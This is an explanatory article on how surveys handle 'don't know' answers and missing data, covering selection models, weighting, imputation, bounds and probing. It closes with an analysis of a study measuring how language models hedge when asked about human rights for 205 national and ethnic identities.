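It is unclear what the gap measures, because the choice of questions may favor men. Fortin-Rittberger notes that most surveys ask about officeholders, parties and the rules of government, and seldom about public services, which some researchers think women know more about than men do. In Finland, the gap fell from 0.15 in 2003 to 0.03 in 2011, but the questions changed from one election to the next.

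Jerit and Barabas tried to remove as many of these problems as they could. They gave 440 students and 274 online workers five questions with pictures, varied the topics, included a question about a female politician and offered no "don't know" option. Men still outscored women by an average of 16 points. The gap was largest, at 24 points, when people had to identify Elizabeth Warren, the new senator for Massachusetts. Neither sample was nationally representative, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a national survey by the Pew Research Center, women also trailed men by 7 to 12 points on all but one of the questions.

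They also found that the gap could shrink quickly. Some participants first saw a list of news stories that happened to mention that Chris Christie was governor of New Jersey. Among those who hadn't seen this, 67 percent of women and 82 percent of men could name the governor, compared with 85 and 89 percent among those who had. The remaining gap therefore seems to be a real difference in what people have picked up that a single sentence can reduce.

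### An experiment on eight policies

Designers of opinion surveys mainly have to decide whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested how that choice affects gaps between people who know a lot about politics and people who know little.

In late 2022, researchers recruited 4,810 Americans from an online panel, matching US adults on age, gender and ethnicity. Each person said whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and a random half could also choose "don't know". Everyone could skip questions, but almost nobody did. Without the "don't know" option, there were 10 non-answers out of 19,240, or 0.05 percent. With it, the non-answer rate was 15 percent, ranging from about 6 percent on the minimum wage to 38.5 percent on the estate tax.

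Offering a "don't know" option lowered average support for the policies from 67.3 percent to 58.8 percent of all respondents. On three issues, a majority for one side disappeared. But among people who took a side, the balance between support and opposition changed by an average of only 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The largest change was 3 points, on COVID vaccine mandates. A researcher who dropped the "don't knows" would have reached nearly the same conclusion about the public as a whole with or without the option.

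Elkjær and Wlezien expected that leaving out the "don't know" option would change results more among people with little political information, because random answers of the kind Converse described would move that group's result toward 50–50. They sorted respondents by how many of five factual questions about politics they answered correctly. The low-information group (18 percent of the sample) got none or one right, and the high-information group (36 percent) got four or five.

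The table shows how far the option moved low-information opinion away from 50–50. The *p* value is the probability of a change at least that large, in either direction, if the option had no effect.

| Issue | Change in low-information group | Gap with high-information group when "don't know" is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10 points (*p* = 0.019) | Smaller |
| Abortion (*Roe v. Wade*) | 7.2 points (*p* = 0.012) | Changes direction |
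| Infrastructure bill | 5.6 points (*p* = 0.023) | Changes direction |
| Transgender military service | 5.0 points (*p* = 0.096) | Larger |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 points (*p* = 0.21) | Little change |
| Border security | Not as predicted | Little change |
| Capital gains tax | Not as predicted | Changes, but against the prediction |
| COVID vaccine mandates | Not as predicted | Changes, but against the prediction |

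On the infrastructure bill, low-information respondents seemed less supportive than high-information respondents when they had to choose a side, and more supportive when they could say "don't know". The same reversal occurred on abortion. High-information opinion hardly changed on the first five issues in the table, so the movement came from low-information respondents.

The prediction failed on the last three. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that people may have been satisficing there, or relying on whatever considerations came to mind instead of guessing. Both explanations are plausible, but they are flexible enough to fit almost any result. The result for vaccine mandates is especially puzzling. Opinion in the full sample moved away from 50–50 as predicted, but opinion in the low-information group, which should have moved most, did not.

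Even where the prediction succeeded, it's unclear which version of the question was more accurate. When offered a "don't know" option on the estate tax, 56 percent of low-information respondents chose it. Among those who took a side, 39 percent wanted to keep the tax. Without the option, the split was close to 50–50. If the 56 percent had all answered at random, support for keeping the tax should have been 0.44 × 39 + 0.56 × 50, or about 45 percent. The remaining few points could easily be chance in a group this small, or they could mean that some people who said "don't know" had opinions and were more likely to favor the tax than those who answered. In that case, offering the option would have caused part of the distortion.

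Other evidence supports the guessing explanation. People who could say "don't know" were more confident in the answers they gave than people without that option, and the difference was largest on the estate tax. When Elkjær and Wlezien repeated some questions with the response options switched, one person who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and then had to take a side wrote in to call the second answer "forced and therefore invalid".

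They estimate that 37 percent of the people who would have said "don't know" if they could answered at random. The estimate is 73 percent in the low-information group and 4 percent in the high-information group. These estimates assume that the rest had the same average opinion as people who answered when "don't know" was available. In the formula, this means that *a* equals *n* for everyone with an opinion, the one case where dropping "don't knows" causes no error.

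The effects were weaker in comparisons by gender, income or education than in comparisons by political information. This makes sense because many women and many people with low incomes follow politics closely. A gap between demographic groups should therefore be less sensitive to the "don't know" option than a gap between people sorted by how much they know about politics.

### Comparisons between countries

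A country can have a higher "don't know" rate because of how researchers conducted the survey there. People skip far fewer questions online than with an interviewer, so the same public may look more opinionated in a web survey than over the phone. Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) reports a test of whether adding an explicit "don't know" option to online surveys would disrupt comparisons with other countries.

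In the test described earlier, a random half of respondents could say that they had never heard of a world leader. Among Americans without that option, 34 percent said they had some confidence in Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, and 42 percent said they had not too much. Among those with the option, these shares were 14 and 17 points lower. The shares with a lot of confidence or none at all were about the same in both groups.

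Moderate answers fell by about the same proportion on both sides. "Some confidence" made up 45 percent of them without the option (34 out of 76) and 44 percent with it (20 out of 45). The option makes a large difference if a researcher reports the share of all Americans with confidence in Modi, but very little if the researcher drops everyone who hasn't heard of him.

The option had its largest effect on a country comparison when it changed Americans' confidence in Olaf Scholz, then chancellor of Germany, by 11 points. Americans' confidence was still relatively low either way compared with the other 23 countries, where it ranged from 16 percent in Argentina to 76 percent in the Netherlands. Pew concluded that adding the option wouldn't greatly change its cross-national findings. That is reassuring for differences of 30 or 40 points, but an 11-point shift could easily reverse the order of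 two countries that are 5 points apart.

Women, people without a college degree and the youngest respondents were the most likely to say they didn't know a leader, much as in the American surveys. Pew found no sign that demographic groups reacted differently to the two versions of the questions.

### Silence about January 6

The people Pew asked about Modi had little reason to hide an opinion. On subjects where people do have a reason, those who don't answer may have very different views from those who answer. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Berinsky's finding that a "don't know" option lets people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on issues such as racial integration.

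The 2022 Health of Democracy Survey asked 1,557 American adults how warmly they felt toward the people who stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. About 6 percent skipped the question, the highest rate in the survey, compared with fewer than 1 percent on an average question. Among all respondents, 14 percent felt warmly toward the insurrectionists and 79 percent felt coldly. If everyone who skipped the question felt warmly, the warm share would be about 20 percent.

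The pattern of skipping gives little support to that guess. Among white respondents, Democrats were more likely to skip than others, and people who relied on Fox News for political news were less likely. Support for democratic norms made no significant difference to skipping in any group. Some sympathizers may still have skipped, but apparently many people with no obvious reason to sympathize did too.

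White women were also about 3 percentage points more likely to skip than white men. Among other respondents, the gap between women and men was about 1 point, and it was no longer significant after controlling for racial attitudes and other political views. Dropping the skipped answers therefore removes a slightly larger share of women than men, but whether this distorts the comparison between them depends on how the people who skipped felt, which was not recorded.

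## What corrections do survey researchers use, and what must be true for them to work?

Researchers who study the January 6 question know how many people skipped it, but not what those people felt. Every correction for item nonresponse relies on an assumption about the missing answers, usually one that the survey's own data can't confirm.

### Three kinds of missing answer

Statisticians classify these assumptions by what determines who gives no answer. The classification goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which set out when a researcher can safely ignore the process that causes missing data.

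Answers are missing completely at random when every answer is equally likely to be missing. For example, a faulty tablet might lose one answer in twenty, regardless of who answered or what they said. The remaining answers are then a random sample of all the answers, so their average differs from the average of all the answers only by chance.

Answers are missing at random when the chance that one is missing depends only on facts the researcher has recorded. Despite the name, the missing answers can be very unevenly spread. People who left school early may say "don't know" about farm subsidies three times as often as graduates. The answers are still missing at random if supporters and opponents of the subsidies with the same schooling say "don't know" equally often.

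Answers are "missing not at random" when the chance that an answer is missing depends on what it would have been, even among people who look alike in the data. For example, two neighbors might have the same age, income and education, but one says "don't know" because they oppose a policy that most people consider decent and want to avoid an awkward moment with the interviewer.

In the formula from the previous section, the error from dropping "don't knows" is *m* × (*a* − *n*), where *n* is the average answer that people who said "don't know" would have given. If answers are missing completely at random, *a* equals *n* apart from chance. If they are missing at random, *a* equals *n* within each set of similar people, though not necessarily overall. If they are missing not at random, *a* and *n* differ even within those sets. Since *n* is unknown, the survey's answers alone can't show whether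 the missing answers are missing at random or not at random.

### Dropping and recoding

Comparing groups without the "don't knows" gives an accurate result only if, in each group, the people who said "don't know" have the same average views as those who answered, or if the groups' errors cancel out.

Some researchers keep everyone in the sample by recoding "don't know" to the midpoint of the scale. This assumes that everyone who says "don't know" holds a middle position, which isn't true of people with no opinion. Recoding also moves a group's average toward the midpoint in proportion to its "don't know" rate. Suppose two groups each average 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 among people who answer, but 10 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other say "don't know". Recoding those responses to 3 gives averages of 3.9 and 3.7, a gap that comes entirely from the recoding.

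Other researchers replace each "don't know" with the average of the people who answered. If they use each group's own average, the estimates are the same as if they had dropped the "don't knows", but the data appear to contain more answers than people gave. With 30 percent missing, the usual formula makes the margin of error 30 percent too small. If they use the average of the whole sample instead, the groups look more alike. In the two-group example from the previous section, this would reduce the false gap from 8.6 points to 6.75, but it would reduce a real gap in the same way.

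*Missing data* (2002), a review in a psychology journal, discourages most older methods for handling missing values. One of the two approaches it recommends is multiple imputation, which uses the same idea as weighting.

### Weighting and imputation

Weighting makes the people who answered stand in for similar people who didn't. The researcher uses recorded facts about each person to estimate their chance of answering, then weights each respondent by one divided by that chance. If half the people of some type answered, each respondent of that type counts twice.

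In the two-group example, group B had 300 "don't knows", and dropping them put support at 51.4 percent when it was really 60. Suppose that half the group has a college degree and that the numbers divide like this:

| | Degree | No degree | All of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Supporters among those who answered | 135 (30%) | 225 (90%) | 360 (51.4%) |
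| Weight per answer | 1.11 | 2 | |
| Supporters after weighting | 150 | 450 | 600 (60%) |

Weighting gives exactly the right answer if the silent people in each column resemble the others in that column. If half of the 250 silent people without a degree are supporters, instead of 90 percent, true support in the group is 50 percent, but the table stays the same. Dropping the "don't knows" then gives an error of 1.4 points, and weighting gives an error of 10 points.

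Bailey (2018), in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response*, gives a more realistic example of how weighting can make things worse. If a poll expects ten young, white, working-class men and gets five, the standard remedy is to count each of them twice. But the five who responded may follow politics more closely than the five who didn't, and hold different views because of it, in which case the poll would give extra weight to unrepresentative people.

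A weight based only on group membership can't correct a gap between groups, because everyone in a group gets the same weight and the group's average doesn't change. Such a weight can correct an estimate for the whole public when one group answers less often, as in the earlier example where men were overrepresented. To change the gap, the weights must vary within a group, as they do in the table for people with and without degrees.

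Imputation fills in missing answers. According to *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026), it is the usual treatment for item nonresponse, while weighting is more common when people don't take part at all.

In multiple imputation, the researcher predicts each missing answer from the person's other data, then draws a value at random from that prediction. In group B, each silent person without a degree would have a 90 percent chance of being counted as a supporter. One draw might produce 221 supporters among the 250, and another 230. The researcher repeats this to create several completed datasets, analyzes each one and averages the results. The margin of error includes the differences between those results, so it isn't too narrow, as it would be if every gap were filled with the same average.

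But imputation would also put support in group B at about 60 percent, whatever the people who didn't answer really thought, because it too assumes that answers are missing at random. More powerful prediction methods still need this assumption. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026), for example, requires it and also requires everyone to have at least some minimum chance of answering. If nobody of a certain type answers, the researcher has no answers from similar people to use for prediction.

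Outside information can sometimes replace the assumption. *Multiple Imputation for Nonignorable Item Nonresponse in Complex Surveys Using Auxiliary Margin* (2020) uses population totals known from other sources. If a researcher knew that 60 percent of group B were supporters, they could calculate support among the silent people as (60 − 0.7 × 51.4) / 0.3, or about 80 percent. This could work for turnout or home ownership, where official figures exist, but official figures for opinions are rare.

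### Selection models

A selection model allows for answers that are missing not at random by estimating how willingness to answer is related to the answer itself. For a yes-or-no question about a policy, it has two equations:

willingness to answer = γ₀ + γ₁*Z* + *u*

support for the policy = β₀ + β₁*X* + *v*

*Z* stands for recorded facts that affect whether someone answers, such as interest in politics, and *X* for recorded facts that affect their opinion, such as party. The two lists can overlap. The researcher estimates the γs and βs. The errors, *u* and *v*, cover everything the researcher didn't record. People answer if their willingness is above zero, and they favor the policy if their support is above zero. The researcher sees opinions only from people who answer.

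The correlation between the two errors, written ρ, runs from −1 to 1. If ρ is zero, people who are more willing to answer than their recorded characteristics predict are no more or less supportive than similar people. Answers are then missing at random, and weighting or imputation is enough to correct for the missing ones. If ρ is positive, whatever makes people more willing to answer also tends to make them more supportive, so people who don't answer are less supportive than similar people who do.

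Researchers can estimate ρ without knowing the opinions of people who didn't answer, by studying people who answered although their recorded characteristics suggested they wouldn't. They usually assume that both errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Among people with a predicted 90 percent chance of answering, nearly everyone answers, and the answerers' average *u* is only about 0.2. Where the predicted chance is 50 percent, only the more willing half answers, and their average *u* is about 0.8. If ρ is 0.75, the average *v* is about 0.15 among the first set of answerers and 0.6 among the second. People who answered despite a lower predicted chance should therefore be more supportive than their recorded characteristics predict. If the data show this pattern, researchers infer that people who didn't answer are less supportive than their own characteristics predict.

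Bailey shows that a selection model can lower its estimate for the population when an unlikely respondent gives a more favorable answer. The model can treat that answer as evidence that the people who didn't respond are different. Weighting does nearly the opposite, using the respondent to represent similar people who didn't respond.

### Why a selection model needs an extra variable

Suppose education is the only recorded variable and it appears in both equations. People with little schooling answer less often, and those who do answer are more supportive of the policy. The supporters among them may have been more willing to answer, or people with little schooling may like the policy more. The model can distinguish these explanations only by the exact shape of the curve it assumes. If education is recorded as a yes-or-no variable, even that isn't enough. *Estimation in a Generalization of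 Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (2018) shows that, in a closely related model, different sets of parameter values can then fit the data equally well.

Researchers therefore want a variable in *Z*, but not in *X*, that affects willingness to answer without directly affecting the opinion. Bailey proposes creating one by randomly giving some people a version of the survey that makes it easier to opt out.

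Suppose a researcher randomly assigns two groups of 1,000 people to different versions of a survey about a policy. In the ordinary version, 900 people answer and 450 of them (50 percent) support the policy. In the version that makes opting out easier, 600 answer and 350 of them (58 percent) support it. Because random assignment should give the two groups the same opinions, the 300 people put off by the second version must have included only about 100 supporters, or a third. The model still has to extrapolate to the 100 people who didn't answer even the ordinary version, but it can use direct evidence about people who are nearly as reluctant.

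In two surveys designed along these lines, Bailey found signs that people who were more willing to respond had more polarized opinions. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in how warmly they felt toward President Obama was 20 points wider among those very willing to respond. A correction would therefore matter a good deal when comparing the parties.

Offering a "don't know" answer at random, as Elkjær and Wlezien did, greatly changes how many people take a side, as the extra variable should. But the extra variable must not directly affect the recorded answers, and leaving out "don't know" can do so by making people guess.

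### Hidden opposition to school integration

Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, used a selection model to look for opinions that Americans were hiding from interviewers. The data came from the 1992 National Election Study, which included a question on whether the federal government should make sure that Black and white children went to the same schools or stay out of the matter. Interviewers first asked whether people were "concerned enough in this question to favor one side or the other".

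At this first step, 35.3 percent gave no opinion, and 49.4 percent of those who answered supported government action. Berinsky suspected that some opponents, including people who opposed it for other reasons, had said they had no opinion because they feared seeming racist.

Berinsky's willingness equation included respondents' political knowledge, how often they discussed politics, whether they could place themselves on a liberal-to-conservative scale, and how hard it had been to get the interview. The support equation included their party, ideology, trust in government, and views on equality, race and morality. Both equations also included age, race, sex, education, income, religion and other background characteristics, so that a shared cause such as education would not be mistaken for a link between the errors.

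The estimate of ρ was 0.753 (standard error 0.224), meaning that people who were more willing to answer than their characteristics predicted were also more supportive of integration. The correction lowered estimated support from 49.4 percent to 35.9 percent. It also widened the estimated gap between Black and white respondents, so analyzing only those who answered may have understated that gap. Berinsky found the same general pattern in the 1990 and 1994 surveys.

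If 35.9 percent of everyone supported integration, and 49.4 percent of those who answered did, then only about 11 percent of those who gave no opinion would have supported it.

The positive correlation also doesn't establish why people gave no opinion. The first step asked whether they were concerned enough to take a side, and someone who wasn't could honestly say no. If people with little concern about segregated schools also tend to think the federal government should stay out of the issue, ρ would be positive even if nobody hid their views. The corrected estimate of overall support could still be right, but it wouldn't be evidence of concealment.

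Berinsky expected that people who were hard to reach would also be reluctant to answer, but none of the three measures of how hard they were to reach had a detectable effect. That leaves political knowledge and discussion as the main variables that predicted willingness to answer and were absent from the support equation. For the correction to work, knowing more about politics must not affect opinions on integration once the other variables are taken into account, which is possible but far from obvious.

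### The 1989 mayoral race as a check

Americans' true opinions on school integration can't be checked, so Berinsky tested the method on an election. In the 1989 race for mayor of New York, David Dinkins, who was Black, led Rudolph Giuliani, who was white, by 14 to 18 points in polls taken days before the vote. Dinkins won by less than two points, according to Berinsky's account. Many people had told pollsters they were undecided, and some may have preferred not to admit that they opposed the Black candidate.

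Berinsky applied a selection model to a poll by ABC News and the *New York Daily News* that ended the day before the election. The poll found 45.9 percent for Dinkins, 35.4 percent for Giuliani and 4.8 percent for someone else, with 14 percent undecided. The estimated ρ was 0.658. Older and Jewish voters were less likely to name a candidate, and their estimated support for Dinkins was lower with the correction than without it.

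| | Dinkins's share of the two-candidate vote |
|---|---|
| Model without correction | 55.3% |
| Model with correction | 51.8% |
| Election result | 51.2% |

In one racially charged contest, a selection model brought a poll close to the known result. This is better evidence than most selection models have, because the correction could have moved the estimate in the wrong direction or much too far.

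Berinsky's selection model doesn't show that undecided voters caused the polling error. If they accounted for all of it, about four in five of them must have voted for Giuliani. That could have happened, but some people who said they would vote for Dinkins may also have changed their minds, stayed home or lied. A model that considers only the undecided could match the election result even if these other voters caused part of the error. Berinsky also knew the result when building the model, so it was not a forecast.

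The estimate of ρ was also uncertain. Its standard error was 0.302, so a conventional 95 percent interval runs from about 0.07 to the maximum of 1. A value at the low end would have made the correction small, so the agreement to within 0.6 points was partly luck.

The New York mayoral check only partly supports the school integration estimate. Both topics were racially sensitive, but the two models used different respondents and variables, and the mayoral model relied on how certain respondents were that they would vote. A good result in New York is a reason to take the 35.9 percent estimate seriously, but not to treat it as a measurement.

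### How far selection models depend on their assumptions

Brandt and Schneider (2007) argue in *Selection Models and the Study of Politics* that many political scientists use nearly the same predictors in both equations of a selection model, which can lead to wrong conclusions about whether selection is present. They also advise on when to abandon such a model.

Freedman and Sekhon (2010), in *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, tested the method on simulated data in which every assumption was true. Each dataset had 1,000 people, of whom about 64 percent answered, close to the share in Berinsky's integration data. They compared three estimates of a coefficient whose true value was 0.75. Ignoring selection gave 0.73 on average. A common shortcut, estimating the two equations one after the other, gave 0.82, which was worse than no correction. Estimating both together, as Berinsky did, gave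 0.75.

Even then, the estimates of ρ varied widely across simulated samples, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when the true value was 0.60. When the recorded facts varied less between people, standard software sometimes stopped before finding the best-fitting values. More seriously, the method depends on the two errors following a joint normal distribution. If they don't, Freedman and Sekhon warn, the estimates are likely to be wrong even in a very large sample. They also ask what justifies using such models to describe behavior at all. A simulation can't settle that, because its data are generated from the model itself.

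Newer methods rely on different assumptions. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, study people who don't take part in a survey at all. They infer how willing respondents were to take part from how they rated the interview, and assume nonrespondents are a step less willing than those who liked it least. Using data from the 2024 American National Election Study and an assumed nonresponse rate of 65 percent, they estimated ρ for eight questions. It was 0.47 for life satisfaction, 0.26 for the importance of religion and 0.14 for the state of the economy. It was indistinguishable from zero for the death penalty, abortion, trust in the media and confidence in the vote count.

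The correction raised the estimated share of Americans who were not at all satisfied with their lives from 2 percent to 15 percent. Unhappy people may avoid surveys, but they may also rate everything lower, including the interview, which would produce the same correlation among respondents, and we could not infer anything from it about nonrespondents. Lafférs and colleagues present the result as an illustration of how sensitive the estimate is, not as a new estimate of American happiness. The range across questions is probably the more useful finding, since it suggests that a correction appropriate for one question may be unnecessary for another.

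### Bounds

Researchers can also avoid assumptions about the people who didn't answer by calculating the lowest and highest possible values. For a yes-or-no question, they count every missing answer as no to get the lowest possible share of yes answers, then as yes to get the highest.

In the two-group example, group A has 540 known supporters and 100 missing answers out of 1,000, so its support is between 54 and 64 percent. Group B has 360 known supporters and 300 missing answers, so its support is between 36 and 66 percent. The difference, A minus B, is smallest when A is at its lowest and B at its highest (54 − 66 = −12 points), and largest when A is at its highest and B at its lowest (64 − 36 = 28 points).

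The bounds in that example include the true gap, zero, but also a large lead for A and a moderate lead for B. More interviews wouldn't narrow the range, because its width, 40 points, is the sum of the two "don't know" rates. With rates of 2 and 3 percent, the range would be only 5 points wide and could easily show which group is more supportive.

A researcher can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the silent people in each group differ from those who answered. With a limit of 20 points, the formula for the error puts support between 58 and 62 percent in A and between about 45 and 57 percent in B, so A leads by 0.6 to 16.6 points. That limit is too low here, even though it sounds cautious, because the silent people in group B were 28.6 points more supportive than those who answered. With a limit of 30 points, the range is −3.4 to 20.6 points and includes zero again. Reporting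 results for several limits lets readers judge how large the difference between silent people and those who answered would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

By the same arithmetic, support for school integration in Berinsky's study could have been anywhere from 32 to 67 percent, since 35.3 percent of answers were missing. His corrected estimate of 35.9 percent falls near the bottom of that range because of the selection model.

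Bounds still assume that the recorded answers are true, so they do not account for people who lied or guessed. They also assume that everyone who said "don't know" has a yes or no to give. If someone has no opinion, there is no missing answer to bound. Researchers also have to add the usual margin of error to the bounds.

### Asking again

Instead of estimating a missing answer, researchers can have interviewers respond to "don't know" by encouraging the person to give the closest answer they can. This assumes that people have an answer to give, and that an answer given under mild pressure means the same as one given freely.

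*The Effect of Probing "Don't Know" Responses on Measurement Quality and Nonresponse* (Kuha, Butt and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this in Bulgaria, Hungary and Portugal in 2013. Interviewers asked 4,470 people eight questions about welfare. Three asked for guesses about the country, such as how many people in every 100 are unemployed. Five were statements to agree or disagree with, such as that most unemployed people don't really try to find a job. For a random three quarters of the sample, interviewers followed each "don't know" with a single probe and repeated the question. For everyone else, they accepted the "don't know".

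About half of the people who first said "don't know" to a question answered it after a probe. But their answers differed from those given without a probe. On all five agree-or-disagree statements, the most common answer after a probe was "neither agree nor disagree".

One possible explanation is that people with moderate views are more likely to say "don't know" at first, in which case probing recovers real opinions that the survey would have missed. Another is that people pick the middle answer to satisfy the interviewer. Random assignment doesn't settle this, because it determined only which respondents would be probed if they said "don't know", and those who said it may differ from those who answered at once.

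Kuha and colleagues distinguished the explanations by using each person's answers to several related questions to estimate the underlying attitude. For example, someone who thinks that people abuse the welfare system should tend to agree both that the unemployed don't try to find work and that employees pretend to be sick. The researchers could then test whether people with the same attitude answer a question differently after a probe. If they do, the probe has changed what the answer measures. If they don't, probed people's answers differ from other people's because their attitudes differ.

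Their statistical model also sorted people into those who answer readily, those who answer only after a probe and those who rarely answer at all. It let attitudes vary between these types, directly or through age, sex and education, so that real differences in attitude between the types would not be mistaken for an effect of the probe.

The probe affected answers more than differences between respondents did. On the statement that benefits are insufficient for people in real need, someone with a given attitude had an estimated 5 percent chance of choosing the middle answer without a probe and a 53 percent chance after one. On the statement about the unemployed, the measure of how strongly answers reflected the underlying attitude fell from 1.79 without a probe to 0.19 after one, which was not significantly different from zero. Probed answers to that question may have contained almost no information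 about what people thought of welfare recipients.

Probing worked better for guesses about the country. Probed answers still reflected people's general impression of how much need there was, though less strongly on two of the three questions. A reluctant guess about unemployment may not be much worse than one given readily, since nearly everyone is guessing.

There is little evidence on any single statement because few people needed probing. The probes produced only about 690 answers across all eight questions. But the team found an effect in each of the three countries for the attitude statements as a whole, and they advise against probing for questions like these. Probing seems to turn open "don't knows", which researchers can at least count, into hidden ones like those the British "neither/nor" experiment uncovered.

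Denman, Baldwin and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing "I Don't Know" Responses and Missing Survey Data*, reached the opposite conclusion in a health survey. When interviewers encouraged people to use the response scale after a first "don't know", 19.6 percent ended up with "don't know" responses, compared with 55.7 percent without the prompt. The prompt also produced stronger correlations between related measures, such as the perceived benefits of a health behavior and the intention to adopt it, than dropping the "don't knows" or recoding them to the midpoint or mean.

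A stronger correlation isn't necessarily more accurate, and this survey had only 266 participants and wasn't designed to test prompts. Kuha and colleagues had a larger randomized experiment and a way to separate the effect of the probe from differences between people, so their warning is better supported for attitude questions. But people may well have usable answers about their own health and not about the welfare system, and Kuha and colleagues note that probing could work better on other subjects.

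## How did one study measure hedging about human rights across 205 identities, and what do its numbers show?

Survey researchers who correct for "don't knows" must make assumptions about answers they never see. A language model's response can be read in full, so researchers can count hedges and compare the counts between groups, whether or not a hedge resembles a missing answer. Javed and colleagues did this with questions about human rights for 205 national and ethnic identities.

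The study concludes that leading models do not endorse human rights equally for everyone, and that the identity named in a question predicts hedging better than the group's statelessness or its country's wealth or level of armed conflict. The first conclusion holds for some models and some identities. The second relies on a comparison that was partly bound to favor identity, whatever the models wrote.

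### The questions, identities and models

The 23 questions come from Articles 3 to 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which cover civil and political rights such as freedom from slavery, a fair hearing and the right to protest. Each question follows the pattern "Should [identity] have the right to own property?", so "yes" endorses the right. Javed and colleagues left out the later articles, on matters such as work and education, because answers about them included extra discussion that their measures couldn't handle well.

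The 205 identities are the people of 194 countries, plus 11 stateless peoples, including Kurds, Rohingya, Uyghurs and Catalans. The researchers also recorded each country's GDP and its level of armed conflict, as measured by an index from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED).

The study tested six commercial models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4) and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with public weights from a family that first appeared in 2023. Each model answered each question once per identity, for a reported total of 4,738 responses. That total is 23 times 206, not 205, so the paper's count of identities is off by one somewhere, but this barely affects the results.

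*Do LLMs exhibit demographic parity in responses to queries about Human Rights?* (Javed, Kay and colleagues, 2025), a first version of the study, was smaller but repeated each question more times. It asked three models from 2024 15 questions about 17 identities, five times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro hedged least, in 8 percent of responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most, in 19 percent. Largely the same identities drew more hedging than average across the models, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.85.

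Hedging was far rarer in the second version. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, hedged in 7 of its 4,738 responses, or 0.15 percent. The models were newer, but the drop can't be attributed to better models alone, because the researchers also changed the questions and the labeling rule and added many identities that are seldom in the news. The first set of identities leaned toward groups involved in conflicts, such as Palestinians, Israelis, Russians and Kurds.

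### What counted as a hedge

The study has three measures: hedging, non-affirmation and "simplified non-affirmation", which is the crude search for the word "yes".

The autoraters chose from eight letters to label the kind of perspective in a response, and only the first three count as hedging. The other five include philosophical limits on a right that have nothing to do with the identity. The researchers discarded these five labels but kept them in the instructions because including them reduced false positives.

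Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini labeled every response, and a response counted as hedging only if both labeled it that way. Their labels matched on 99.5 percent of GPT-4.1 Mini's own responses, but hedging was so rare that the roughly two dozen mismatches outnumbered the seven responses both labeled as hedging.

### Results by model, right and wording

Javed and colleagues report prevalence, the percentage of identities for which a model hedged or failed to affirm *at least once* in 23 questions. The table's last two columns give hedging for two rewordings: one begins "Given their history, should…", and the other asks whether the group should "be denied" the right.

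| | Hedged | Did not affirm | Hedged, "given their history" | Hedged, "be denied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% | 11.1% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% | 14.6% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 27.7% | 24.8% | 25.7% |

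Gemini 2.5 Pro hedges in only around 2 percent of its responses. Its prevalence of 28.6 percent is the share of identities for which it hedges at least once. This share rises with the number of questions. A model that hedges at random in 1 percent of responses will hedge at least once for about 21 percent of identities if it is asked 23 questions about each, and for 37 percent if it is asked 46.

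The simplified measure gives quite different results. By that measure, GPT-4.1 Mini failed to affirm at least one right for 82.5 percent of identities, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1.9 percent. An answer can firmly endorse a right without the word "yes", so these results mostly reflect style.

No model hedged on slavery or torture. The right to take part in elections drew the most hedging, and the right to return to one's country drew the most non-affirmation. Property, protest and displacement also had high rates of both. Javed and colleagues argue that a model faithful to human rights law would treat these rights as indivisible, and that the models instead reflect real-world politics.

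Mentioning history increased hedging in every model. It also raised non-affirmation in the two Claude models, from about 5 percent of identities to 44 percent for Sonnet 4 and 34 percent for Opus 4.1, but lowered it in both Gemini models. Javed and colleagues write that the history wording raised simplified non-affirmation too. Their table for that wording can't confirm this, because its figures for the simplified measure are identical to those for the original questions.

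The "denied" wording cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's hedging by nearly two thirds and doubled GPT-4.1's. Hedging depended significantly on identity in all seven models with the history wording, but only in Gemini 2.5 Pro with the "denied" wording. The researchers describe the disparity as robust to rephrasing, which fits the history wording results better than the "denied" wording results.

### Steering Mistral-7B

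Because Mistral-7B's weights are public, the researchers could also try to reduce its hedging and non-affirmation by altering its internal activity while it generated answers. Group steering, which pushes the model toward ignoring the group's identity, worked best and improved all three measures for the identities taken together. Methods that used orthogonalization, which tries to remove all of the model's associations with an identity, produced worse results than no intervention. Orthogonalizing the group also impaired the model's recall of capital cities, which group steering did not.

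Much of this evidence comes from the tenth of identities with the worst results before steering. Some of those would probably have improved in a second run even without steering, because the worst results in a single run are partly due to chance. Mistral-7B also had much less safety training than the commercial models, so steering might work differently in them.

### Chi-square when hedges are rare

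Javed and colleagues used a chi-square test to find out whether hedging depends on identity. The test measures how far the actual counts are from those expected if identity made no difference. They converted chi-square into Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When there are two outcomes, such as hedged and not hedged, V is the square root of the ratio of chi-square to the number of responses.

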